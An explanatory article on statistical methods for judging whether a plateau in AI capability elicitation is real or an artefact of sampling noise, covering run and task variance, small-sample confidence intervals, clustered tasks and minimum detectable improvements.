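# Telling a real plateau in capability elicitation from sampling noise

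## What a plateau claim says and how noise can imitate one

Developers and outside testers measure what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks and counting its successes. The count depends on both the model and how the testers use it. A language model that fails a programming task when given only a bare question may solve it when given a command line for running its code, a clearer instruction and room to check its work. Evaluators therefore look for the conditions under which a trained model performs well, and they call this work *elicitation*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines elicitation as the process of unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, in order to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the evaluation. When the purpose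 is to judge danger, that level is usually the model's best performance.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists common elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts. They give it tools such as a Python interpreter or internet access, let it produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. They also build scaffolds, which are programs that pass the model the results of its actions and prompt it for the next step. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A *setup* is the combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, any fine-tuning (further training on a small body of examples) and budget (the amount of text,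 time or money the model may use on a task). A *run* is one try by the model at one task, and the *score* is the average success rate over all the tasks under one setup.

An evaluator who stops elicitation too early understates what the model can do, sometimes by a lot. In 2024 Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google presented Project Naptime, a scaffold for research on software vulnerabilities, and tried it on an existing cybersecurity benchmark. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that a model that had done poorly before could, with the new scaffold, exploit 71% of a set of vulnerabilities with one run at each, and all of them with several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Google DeepMind, puts the gain on that benchmark at as much as twentyfold. It also warns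 that a developer may release a model widely with safeguards that suit the low score, and somebody may then discover a technique that makes those safeguards inadequate. A small token budget can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens (fragments of words) and might reach 30% with 50 million.

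According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI now requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art, minimise under-elicitation, and match the capabilities of potential misusers. The requirement to minimise under-elicitation does not specify how much elicitation is enough.

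The technical literature does not supply one either. Shah and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score that a model could probably reach with about as much post-training effort as a motivated bad actor would spend. But because there will always be some way to improve the model's performance, they write, "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They consider a conservative rule, under which evaluators put in more effort, weighted by its quality, than a threat actor probably would, but they think it is likely too conservative and a poor use of safety work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* states that no principled method exists for telling whether an evaluator has elicited a capability optimally.

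Evaluators often fall back on the score itself to decide when to stop. They change the prompt, add a tool, and raise the budget until the score stops moving. They then infer from the lack of improvement that further changes would not raise the score either.

### What the claim has to name

If some improvement is always possible, the claim that nothing more can be gained is false for nearly every model, so a useful claim has to be narrower. A *plateau* is a state in which further effort of a stated kind yields no gain larger than a stated margin on a stated set of tasks. The evaluator specifies all three.

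The kind of effort is the easiest part of a plateau claim to leave out, but without it "no gain after twenty tries" could mean several things. The evaluator may have run the model twenty times on every task under a single setup, with the later runs solving no task that the earlier ones had missed. They may instead have let each run go on for twenty times as many tokens, or written twenty new prompts and scaffolds, none of which beat the original.

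Extra runs under one setup give a more precise estimate of the model's ordinary success rate but do not change that rate. They can raise the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. Evaluators report this as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. A larger budget per run instead lets the model continue one line of work, notice mistakes and repair them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* draws this distinction between one long run and several shorter ones, and adds that if the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the score is only a lower bound.

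The remaining kind of effort is trying new setups. Each change of setup made in the hope of a higher score is an *attempt*. Raising the budget is strictly a change of setup too, but budgets lie on a scale, so an evaluator can plot the score against tokens and look for where the curve bends. Prompts and scaffolds have no such order, so nineteen failed prompts are weak evidence about whether an idea nobody has had yet would work.

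When more of one kind of effort stops improving results, another kind may still improve them. When AISI tested its agents with very large token budgets, it also gave them a tool that condenses their earlier work so that they could keep track of it. Without a change like this to the scaffold, a model may stop gaining from extra tokens simply because it has lost track of what it has done.

A plateau claim should also name its tasks, for a similar reason. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that capability claims in general are really claims about a testing configuration if they don't describe the elicitation behind them. This objection applies even more strongly here, because a plateau claim concerns effort that nobody has yet made. Better tools may bring no gain on forty tasks and a large gain on forty others that are equally relevant to the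 decision.

The last element is the *margin*, the smallest improvement that would matter to the decision. Shah and colleagues describe how a developer picks a capability threshold, a level at which serious misuse becomes possible, and maps it to a score on an evaluation. If the threshold corresponds to 50% and the model scores 30%, overlooking a gain of 2 points is harmless, but overlooking a gain of 20 points would hide that the model can reach the threshold. A margin is also necessary because no finite test can show that a gain is exactly zero. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that the usual significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. A researcher can show that any effect is too small to be meaningful, but only after deciding what size would be meaningful. The evaluator should choose the margin before testing,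 because someone who has seen the scores can choose a margin that fits them.

A complete claim might then be that, on these tasks and with this scaffold, a budget above 10 million tokens per run would raise the score by less than 5 points. This claim is much narrower than "the model has reached its limit", and an evaluator can test it.

### Why a score stays flat

If an evaluator makes a change and the score does not move, the plateau may be real, with no gain larger than the margin left to find. The change may also have helped, but too little for the test to detect. Or a fault in the setup may be holding the score down whatever else the evaluator changes. Examples from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal, an answer that the model submits unchecked with plenty of budget left, and a wrong token limit.

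These explanations call for different remedies. More tasks and more runs can distinguish a real plateau from a gain too small to detect, but they won't reveal a fault in the setup. If the instructions are truncated, a thousand runs will only measure more precisely how the model performs with truncated instructions. To find the fault, the evaluator has to read what the model did. More than one explanation can also be true at once. If a token limit that is too low ends half of the runs before the model can finish, a better prompt can help only in the other half, so the test may miss a gain it would otherwise have detected.

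The same ambiguity arises in other sciences. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data were too insensitive to detect it, because of a small sample or a poor design. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* reports that around half of published papers across several fields wrongly conclude "no effect" from a non-significant result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical education misread significance and confidence intervals, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI evaluators to do better.

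### What chance can do in a hundred tosses

Chance affects evaluation scores in two ways. First, the model answers the same task differently on different runs. According to the International Network's guidance, some of this variation persists even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of factors such as how a provider batches requests. Second, scores depend on which tasks are used, and these are a small sample of those the evaluator could equally well have chosen.

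A tester wants to know whether a coin is loaded towards heads, but can only toss it 100 times and count. Even a fair coin will rarely give exactly 50 heads. If the tester repeated the 100 tosses many times with a fair coin, the share of heads would scatter around 50%, typically missing it by about 5 percentage points. This typical miss is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of a result over imagined repetitions of the whole measurement. For the share of heads it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of heads and n is the number of tosses, so here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

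Say the tester counts 52 heads. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors to either side, from 42% to 62%, and covers the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the count. The 95% describes the method, not the single interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if many intervals are computed this way with valid assumptions, 95% of them on average will contain the true value. The tester's interval includes 50%, the value for a fair coin, but it also includes 60%, so a count of 52 does not rule out a heavily loaded coin.

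The tester needs to choose a decision rule before tossing. Suppose the rule is to call the coin loaded at 59 heads or more. A fair coin reaches 59 heads by luck about 4 times in 100. This is the *false alarm rate*, which researchers by convention usually cap at 5%. *Power* is the chance that the rule catches a loaded coin, and it depends on how heavily the coin is loaded. The power is about 91% for a coin with a 65% chance of heads, 62% for a 60% coin, and 24% for a 55% coin, so the tester will pass the 55% coin as fair roughly three times in four.

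Power rises with effect size and sample size, as *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* explains. A common target is 80%, which *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* recommends for psychology and education. The tester would need a little over 600 tosses to detect the 55% coin with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. With only 100 tosses, the coin's bias is "drowned in noise", a phrase Greenland and colleagues use for small studies.

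A new setup that truly adds 5 points is like the 55% coin. The evaluator has a harder task than the coin tester, because the tester knows that a fair coin gives 50%, whereas the evaluator has only a measurement of the old setup, which has its own error. Three coins, each with a 55% chance of heads, will all pass as fair about 44% of the time. In the same way, an evaluator can miss three real gains in a row, and the result looks just like a plateau.

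### A small evaluation

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 40 tasks, using a plain starting setup. The model succeeds in 60 of the 200 runs, a score of 30%. The evaluator then tries other prompts and tools, and the score stays close to 30%.

The model's chance of success in one run, now called p, differs from task to task. The variance of that run is p(1 − p), the same quantity that appeared under the square root for the coin. It is largest, at 0.25, for a task the model solves half the time, and zero for a task it always or never solves. Over these 40 tasks it averages 0.12, because the model nearly always fails at many of them and nearly always succeeds at some others. The evaluator needs to know how far chance alone could move the flat score before drawing conclusions from it.

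## Measuring noise and putting an interval on a small-set score

Before changing anything, the evaluator should rerun the existing setup. With the same model, prompt, tools and budget, any change in the score is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this check, which it calls a null test, in a method for finding out whether fine-tuning has changed how a model behaves. The test compares two independent samples of the same model, so the difference should be zero. The evaluator can use how far it usually falls from zero to judge which later differences to take seriously.

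In the running example, the five runs per task already provide the reruns, because the evaluator can sort the 200 runs into five sweeps, each with one run on every task. The sweeps might solve 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15 of the 40 tasks, for scores of 22.5%, 27.5%, 30%, 32.5% and 37.5%. If the evaluator had run only the lowest-scoring sweep, changed a few words of the prompt, and then run only the highest-scoring one, the new prompt would have seemed to raise the score by 15 points, or to lower it by 15 if the sweeps had come in the opposite order.

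### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did the same thing on a much larger scale. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent (a model working through a scaffold with tools) must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the repair. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs across twelve configurations.

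The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B, for instance, averaged 23.9% in one scaffold at its recommended temperature, but one sweep scored 21.4% and another 26.4%. Most papers on agents report one sweep, so Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a published improvement of 2 or 3 points may be entirely due to chance.

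The gap between the best and worst sweep scores is easy to picture, but it tends to grow as an evaluator adds sweeps, so the standard deviation of the scores is easier to reuse. On a set of 500 tasks, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across the twelve configurations, with a median of 1.5. Run noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so on 40 tasks of the same sort a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 1.5 × √(500/40), or about 5.3 points. The five invented sweeps above have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so their spread is ordinary.

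Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the noise. The standard deviations then ran from 1.0 to 1.8 points, if anything slightly higher than at the recommended settings. Request batching, floating-point rounding and parallel hardware still disturb the model's calculations a little, which is enough to change a token. Temperature zero can also lower the score, which matters more to an evaluator looking for a model's best performance. One agent, DeepSWE-preview in the simpler of the two scaffolds, fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero, losing about a third of its score.

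Small disturbances have large effects because a language model writes one token at a time and every token depends on all the earlier ones. Once two runs differ in a single token, everything afterwards can differ too. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that they first differed within the first 1% of the run. In one pair, Qwen3-32B was working at temperature zero on a task from Django, a web framework. The two runs shared their first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote that it would search for a particular class in one run and look through the source code in the other. This difference in wording led to different first commands, one searching a single file and the other a whole directory. In the first run, the model inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the file, while in the second it found the right place and passed the tests. The researchers expect longer tasks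 to amplify this effect but have not measured it.

### Splitting the variance into run noise and task noise

Five sweeps show that the score varies but give only a rough estimate of how much. The usual 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 3 to 16 points. The evaluator can get a much more stable estimate from the variation within each task, since each of the 40 tasks was run five times.

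Let n be the number of tasks and m the number of runs per task, with p again the model's chance of success in one run at a task. Two quantities then describe the noise. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks and measures how inconsistent the model is on a given task. B is the variance of p from one task to another and measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model. If the tasks are an independent random draw from a large population, the variance of the score is

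variance = B/n + W/(n × m)

and the standard error is its square root. B/n is the task noise, W/(n × m) the run noise.

The evaluator can estimate both W and B from the same spreadsheet of results. For a task with c successes in m runs, the estimate of p(1 − p) is (c/m) × (1 − c/m) × m/(m − 1). The last factor is needed because a small number of runs tends to make the model look more consistent than it is. With five runs, a task solved once or four times contributes 0.20, a task solved twice or three times contributes 0.30, and a task solved never or always contributes 0. W is the average of these contributions, which is 0.12 in the example. B + W is the total variance of a single run on a randomly chosen task, which depends only on the overall score. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so B is about 0.09.

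The variance from run noise is therefore 0.12/200 = 0.0006, a standard error of 2.4 points. The variance from task noise is 0.09/40 = 0.00225. The two sum to 0.00285, a standard error of 5.3 points. The table shows how both standard errors change if the evaluator changes the number of runs and keeps the 40 tasks.

| Runs per task | Standard error for these 40 tasks only | Standard error for the wider population |
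|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 1.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.7 points |

More runs can bring run noise close to zero, but task noise shrinks only with more tasks. Going from five runs to twenty takes four times the compute and makes the estimate for the wider population of tasks less than half a point more precise.

A common mistake is to treat the 200 runs as 200 independent results. That gives a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, which is too large for the score on these 40 tasks and much too small for the score on tasks in general.

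The value of W is invented but plausible. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which implies a W of about 0.11. Their least and most noisy configurations imply roughly 0.02 and 0.16. Because W varies this much, an evaluator should measure it for the model and tasks at hand instead of using a value from elsewhere.

### These 40 tasks, or tasks like them

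The choice between the two standard errors depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those. The best estimate of both may be the same 30%, but only the standard error for generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions ended up in the set.

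NIST's *New Report*, an article introducing that publication, shows the consequences on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The standard method divides the standard deviation of the question results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes task noise, which cannot affect a fixed set of questions. Some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy.

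An evaluator who wants to know whether the score changed by more than it would on a rerun needs the narrow figure, 2.4 points. The wide figure, 5.3 points, applies to claims about what the model can do at this kind of work, such as that it remains below a danger threshold, because people who misuse the model won't restrict themselves to those 40 tasks. When an evaluator compares two setups on the same tasks, much of the task noise cancels out, as the next section explains.

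The two figures are the ends of one range. Suppose the 40 tasks are a random draw from a bank of 80, and the evaluator wants the score on the whole bank. Survey statisticians multiply the task noise by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of tasks sampled and N is the size of the bank, because only the unsampled part of the bank adds task noise. Here the factor is one half, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. The factor is zero if the 40 tasks are the whole bank, which leaves only run noise, and one if the bank is infinite.

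The wide figure also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the population of interest, which is true of few evaluations. Evaluators usually write tasks themselves or take what is available. If they have left out a whole type of task, or kept only the tasks that are easy to grade automatically, the score may be biased in a way that no standard error includes. So 5.3 points is better read as a minimum for the uncertainty about the wider population.

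Two tests with the same score can have different mixes of the two kinds of noise. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' results on the table problems were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more from question to question. In the terms used above, the table problems have a small W and a large B, so extra runs would reduce the noise only a little, and extra questions would reduce it more.

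Keller and colleagues estimate such components with generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw and estimate the spread of difficulties along with each AI system's ability. In tests on simulated data and on 22 language models over three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, provided that their additional assumptions were right. An evaluator with one language model and 40 tasks has far less data to check those assumptions, and the simple split above is usually enough.

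### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

Most people calculate a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve. The guarantee doesn't extend to a few dozen results, which is all that many evaluations of advanced models have. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists some examples: 15 problems in the mathematics competition AIME, 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, and an average of 55 examples per task in LiveBench. Good tasks at this level are expensive to make. One data set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

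To test the usual interval, they simulated evaluations in which they knew the model's true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. This share is the method's *coverage*, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Coverage was only 92.5% even at 100 questions, and it was lower on the smaller sets.

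The shortfall has two causes. The distribution of success counts on a small set is skewed, especially when the true rate is near 0 or 1, but the interval is symmetric. The interval's width is also estimated from the same data as its centre. If a low score is even lower by chance, p(1 − p) is smaller too, so the interval is narrower when it needs to extend further to include the true rate.

For 40 tasks run once each, the coverage can be calculated exactly. If the model's true rate is 30%, the usual interval contains it 93% of the time. The whole interval lies below the true rate in about 5.5% of evaluations and above it in only 1.5%, so when it misses, it usually understates what the model can do. If the true rate is 5%, coverage falls to 87%. Such a model solves no tasks in about one evaluation in eight, which makes the estimated standard error zero and shrinks the interval to the single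 point 0%. One would expect rates this low when testing for a dangerous capability that is only just emerging.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval is fine with thousands of questions. They don't name a number at which it becomes safe, because that number would depend on the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. They argue that better methods are just as easy to use and lose nothing on large sets. For a mid-range score on 40 tasks, the usual interval's coverage falls short by only a couple of percentage points, so an evaluator who has used it there has little reason to worry. The shortfall is larger for scores near 0% or 100%.

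### Two intervals for 12 successes on 40 tasks

In the middle sweep of the example, 12 of 40 tasks succeeded, with each task run once. The usual method gives an interval of 30% ± 14.2 points, or 15.8% to 44.2%.

The *Wilson interval* starts from the other end. It goes through the possible true rates p and keeps each one for which the observed score is an unsurprising result, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error in this test is √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated from the candidate p and not from the observed score. A candidate of 17% fails, because a model with that true rate would have a standard error of 5.9 points, and 30% is more than two of those away. A candidate of 20% passes. Solving for the two borderline rates gives a formula, in which s is the observed score and z is 1.96:

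(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 out of 40, the result is 18.1% to 45.4%. This interval is slightly narrower than the usual one and shifted upward, so it extends further above the score than below it. It always stays between 0 and 100%, and it still has width when the model solves nothing. For 0 successes out of 40, it runs from 0% to 8.8%.

The second method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the success rate before seeing results, and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution after 12 successes and 28 failures is a Beta distribution with parameters 13 and 29, one more than each count. The middle 95% of this distribution, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 18.1% to 45.5%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability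 of lying inside it. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

The two methods use different ideas of probability, but their results differ by a tenth of a point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which some software offers as the safe choice, is wider than necessary.

A larger comparison supports this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested eleven interval methods on simulated pass/fail evaluations in order to choose the defaults for evalstats, a free Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulated models had true pass rates from 2% to 98%. This is how often some of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate, averaged over those pass rates:

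| Number of tasks | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual normal interval | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Jeffreys (Beta with another prior) | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The failures in the upper rows look worse than the ones Bowyer and colleagues found, mainly because more than half of the simulated pass rates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the usual interval contained the true pass rate 91% of the time with 30 tasks and 95% with 100. The Wilson interval contained it about 96% of the time throughout. In the worst single case of the simulation, the usual interval contained the true rate 17% of the time and the Wilson interval 91%. The package uses the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score and gives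 no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

The method in the bootstrap row can also be unreliable on small task sets, though many evaluators believe that resampling protects them from the weaknesses of the normal approximation. A *bootstrap* draws a new data set of the same size from the observed results, with repetition allowed, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Each resample contains only observed results, so if the model failed all 15 tasks, every resample will also show 15 failures. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 tasks.

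### When every task has several runs

The Wilson interval and the simple Beta interval assume one independent result per task. Applying them to 60 successes out of 200 runs would give an interval from 24% to 37%, which is too narrow because it counts repeated runs as new tasks, the mistake described earlier.

Resampling can account for the grouping of runs by task if the evaluator resamples the right units. For an interval about the wider population, the evaluator draws 40 tasks with replacement and keeps all five runs of each drawn task together. The resampled scores then reflect both differences in task difficulty and the model's inconsistency between runs. For an interval about the fixed set, the evaluator keeps the 40 tasks and draws five runs with replacement within each. This captures only run noise, and with five runs it underestimates that noise by about a tenth. The estimate is too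 small because a task solved in none or all of its five runs never varies in the resamples, although the model might well be less consistent than that. Reports that give only "a bootstrap 95% interval" don't specify which method the evaluator used, and in the example the two intervals differ in width by more than a factor of two.

Since the bootstrap is unreliable on small sets, it may be better to work with the 40 task averages directly. Each average is a number between 0 and 1, and for such scores Arawjo recommends a t-interval on the log-odds scale. This method converts the average and its standard error to log-odds, adds and subtracts a little over two standard errors, and converts the ends back, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. In simulations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every sample size from 15 to 100, including when many of the scores were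 zero. For the example, it gives about 20% to 42%. The evalstats package also contains a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves testing it to later work. For the 40 tasks alone, where the 200 runs are independent once the tasks are fixed, it is good enough to take 30% plus or minus two standard errors of 2.4 points each, which gives roughly 25% to 35%.

A third way is to describe the structure in a *hierarchical model*. Bowyer and colleagues developed theirs for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text, but it works equally well for repeated runs if each task's five runs are treated as a group. The model has an overall success rate, θ, and a number d that controls how closely the groups follow it. Each group has its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). A large d gives all groups nearly the same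 rate, while a small d puts many of the rates close to 0 or 1. To fit the model, a computer draws thousands of pairs of θ and d from their priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed number of successes in every group, and computes the interval for θ from the weighted draws.

In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method that reached the right coverage at every sample size. The test favored the method, because they generated the data from the same model they fitted. When they tried data that did not match their priors, the Bayesian intervals generally covered no worse than the usual ones and often better.

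### Tasks that come in families

The 40 tasks are often related, though we have so far counted them as separate pieces of evidence. Several may use the same code base, or someone may have made ten of them by changing the numbers in one original. If the model handles one task in such a family, it will probably handle the others, so the evaluator learns less from each additional one than from an unrelated task.

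Survey researchers measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which the variance of the score exceeds what it would be for the same number of unrelated tasks. If tasks come in families of V and results from the same family have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (V − 1)ρ. The formula also reproduces the earlier result for repeated runs, where each task is a family of five runs and ρ is B/(B + W) = 0.09/0.21, or 0.43. The design effect is then 2.7, so 200 runs carry as much information about the wider population as 74 tasks run once each.

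The standard way to handle families of tasks is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought to language model evaluation. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of results in the same family, the product of their differences from the average. When members of a family tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Kaplan's method for detecting changes in behaviour also accounts for similarity within groups. Kaplan asks each of 30 questions in six paraphrases and, because answers to paraphrases of the same question resemble one another, resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

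How much this matters varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two. One, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems, with many variants made from each template. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and changed the number of templates they came from. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 templates of ten variants each. An interval that ignored the templates stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. If the example's 40 tasks were five variants each of eight templates with a correlation that strong, the standard error would double from 5.3 points to 10.6.

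The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. Outcomes on tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated, typically at 0.03 to 0.04. Even so, scores on 40 tasks from only two repositories had a standard deviation about 1.25 times as large as scores on 40 tasks drawn at random, which made them about as precise as scores on 26 random tasks. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight repositories removed this loss of precision.

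Clustered methods have their own weakness on small evaluations because they must estimate how much families vary from only the few in the sample. Qiu tested intervals built by resampling whole repositories in sets of 40 tasks. The intervals covered the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two, and never with one, since resampling a single repository produces no variation. Neither running the same tasks more times nor applying a better formula to the same results can fix this.

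The missing information has to come from outside, so Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Using results from ten earlier systems brought coverage on SWE-bench back to 94% or 95%, and using three worked nearly as well. Because ρ varied a good deal between systems, the estimate suits a typical model better than any particular one. The correction was too weak for pass@16, and coverage reached only 76% on the most concentrated mathematics sets.

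An evaluator who is still choosing tasks can avoid most of the problem by taking a few from each of many sources. If the tasks are already chosen, the evaluator should at least record where each came from and count the sources. Shared sources affect how well a score of 30% on these tasks generalizes to others, but they don't change the 2.4 points of run noise on the fixed set, because related tasks still get independent runs.

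## The smallest improvement an evaluation can detect

The evaluator now rewrites the prompt, runs the new version five times on each of the same 40 tasks, and gets 31% instead of 30%. The difference between the two scores contains the noise of both. To interpret the one-point gain, the evaluator needs to know the smallest real improvement this comparison can reliably detect. The evaluator can calculate this before the new runs begin, because it depends on the design of the comparison and on noise already measured.

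### Comparing setups task by task

A *paired comparison* runs both setups on the same tasks, subtracts the results task by task, and averages the differences. A hard task lowers both results, so subtracting them removes the variation in difficulty that causes most of the uncertainty about the wider population.

Two sources of noise remain. Each setup still has run noise. The new prompt may also help more on some tasks than on others, so another set of tasks would have shown a different average gain. Let D be the variance, from task to task, of the true difference between the two success chances, and let W₁ and W₂ be the run variances of the old and new setups. With m runs per task under each setup, the observed difference on a task is the true difference plus two independent errors, whose variances average W₁/m and W₂/m. These variances add up, and averaging over n tasks divides the sum by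 n:

standard error of the gain = √([D + (W₁ + W₂)/m] / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives this formula for comparing two models, but it applies equally to two setups of one model. D replaces B, the variance in difficulty. In the example, B is 0.09, so success chances vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the effect of the new prompt varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, D is only 0.01.

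For a claim about these 40 tasks alone, D drops out of the standard error too. If both setups have a run variance of 0.12, the standard error is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points. For a claim about the wider population, the evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the 40 observed differences by √40. This includes both sources of noise, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate D separately.

The subtraction works only if both setups are tested on the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one arm altered the code repository before giving it to the agent and the other did not. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed, even though their labels matched.

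### From the standard error to a detectable gain

The evaluator counts a measured gain as real if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, because noise alone produces a result that high only 5% of the time. A true gain of that size would go undetected half the time, since the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The *minimum detectable improvement* is therefore about 2.49 standard errors. Many publications use 2.80, the figure for detecting a change in either direction. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new setup is better can use 2.49.

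The table gives the minimum detectable improvement for the example, in points, with D at 0.01. In the last column, each setup gets its own random set of 40 tasks.

| Runs per task and setup | Same tasks, claim about these 40 | Same tasks, claim about the wider population | Different tasks, claim about the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 17.2 |
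| Unlimited | 0 | 3.9 | 16.7 |

An evaluator who compares scores from different tasks cannot reliably detect a gain of 15 points, even with unlimited runs. Using the same tasks takes no extra resources and, at five runs, halves the smallest improvement the evaluator can detect.

Five runs are still too few to detect small gains reliably. If the new prompt adds 5 points on these 40 tasks, the comparison will detect the gain only 42% of the time. Any gain it detects will measure at least 5.7 points, because smaller results don't pass the test, so every detected gain is an overestimate. Jarmak warns of this exaggeration in underpowered studies and gives a small example of a misleading lead. One configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a lead of 0.300 on one task. When Jarmak ran the five tasks three times per configuration, the overall lead shrank to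 0.0035 and the difference on that one task vanished.

An evaluator who plans to compare many prompts with the same starting setup can save some compute by giving that setup more runs than each new prompt. The formula then uses W₁/m₁ + W₂/m₂. If the starting setup gets 20 runs per task and each new prompt gets five, the minimum detectable improvement on these tasks falls from 8.6 to 6.8 points. The evaluator does the extra runs once and reuses them in every later comparison with the starting setup.

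Larger benchmarks still need repeated runs to detect small gains. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on a single task, improving a machine-learning program. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to resolve the differences they saw between agents.

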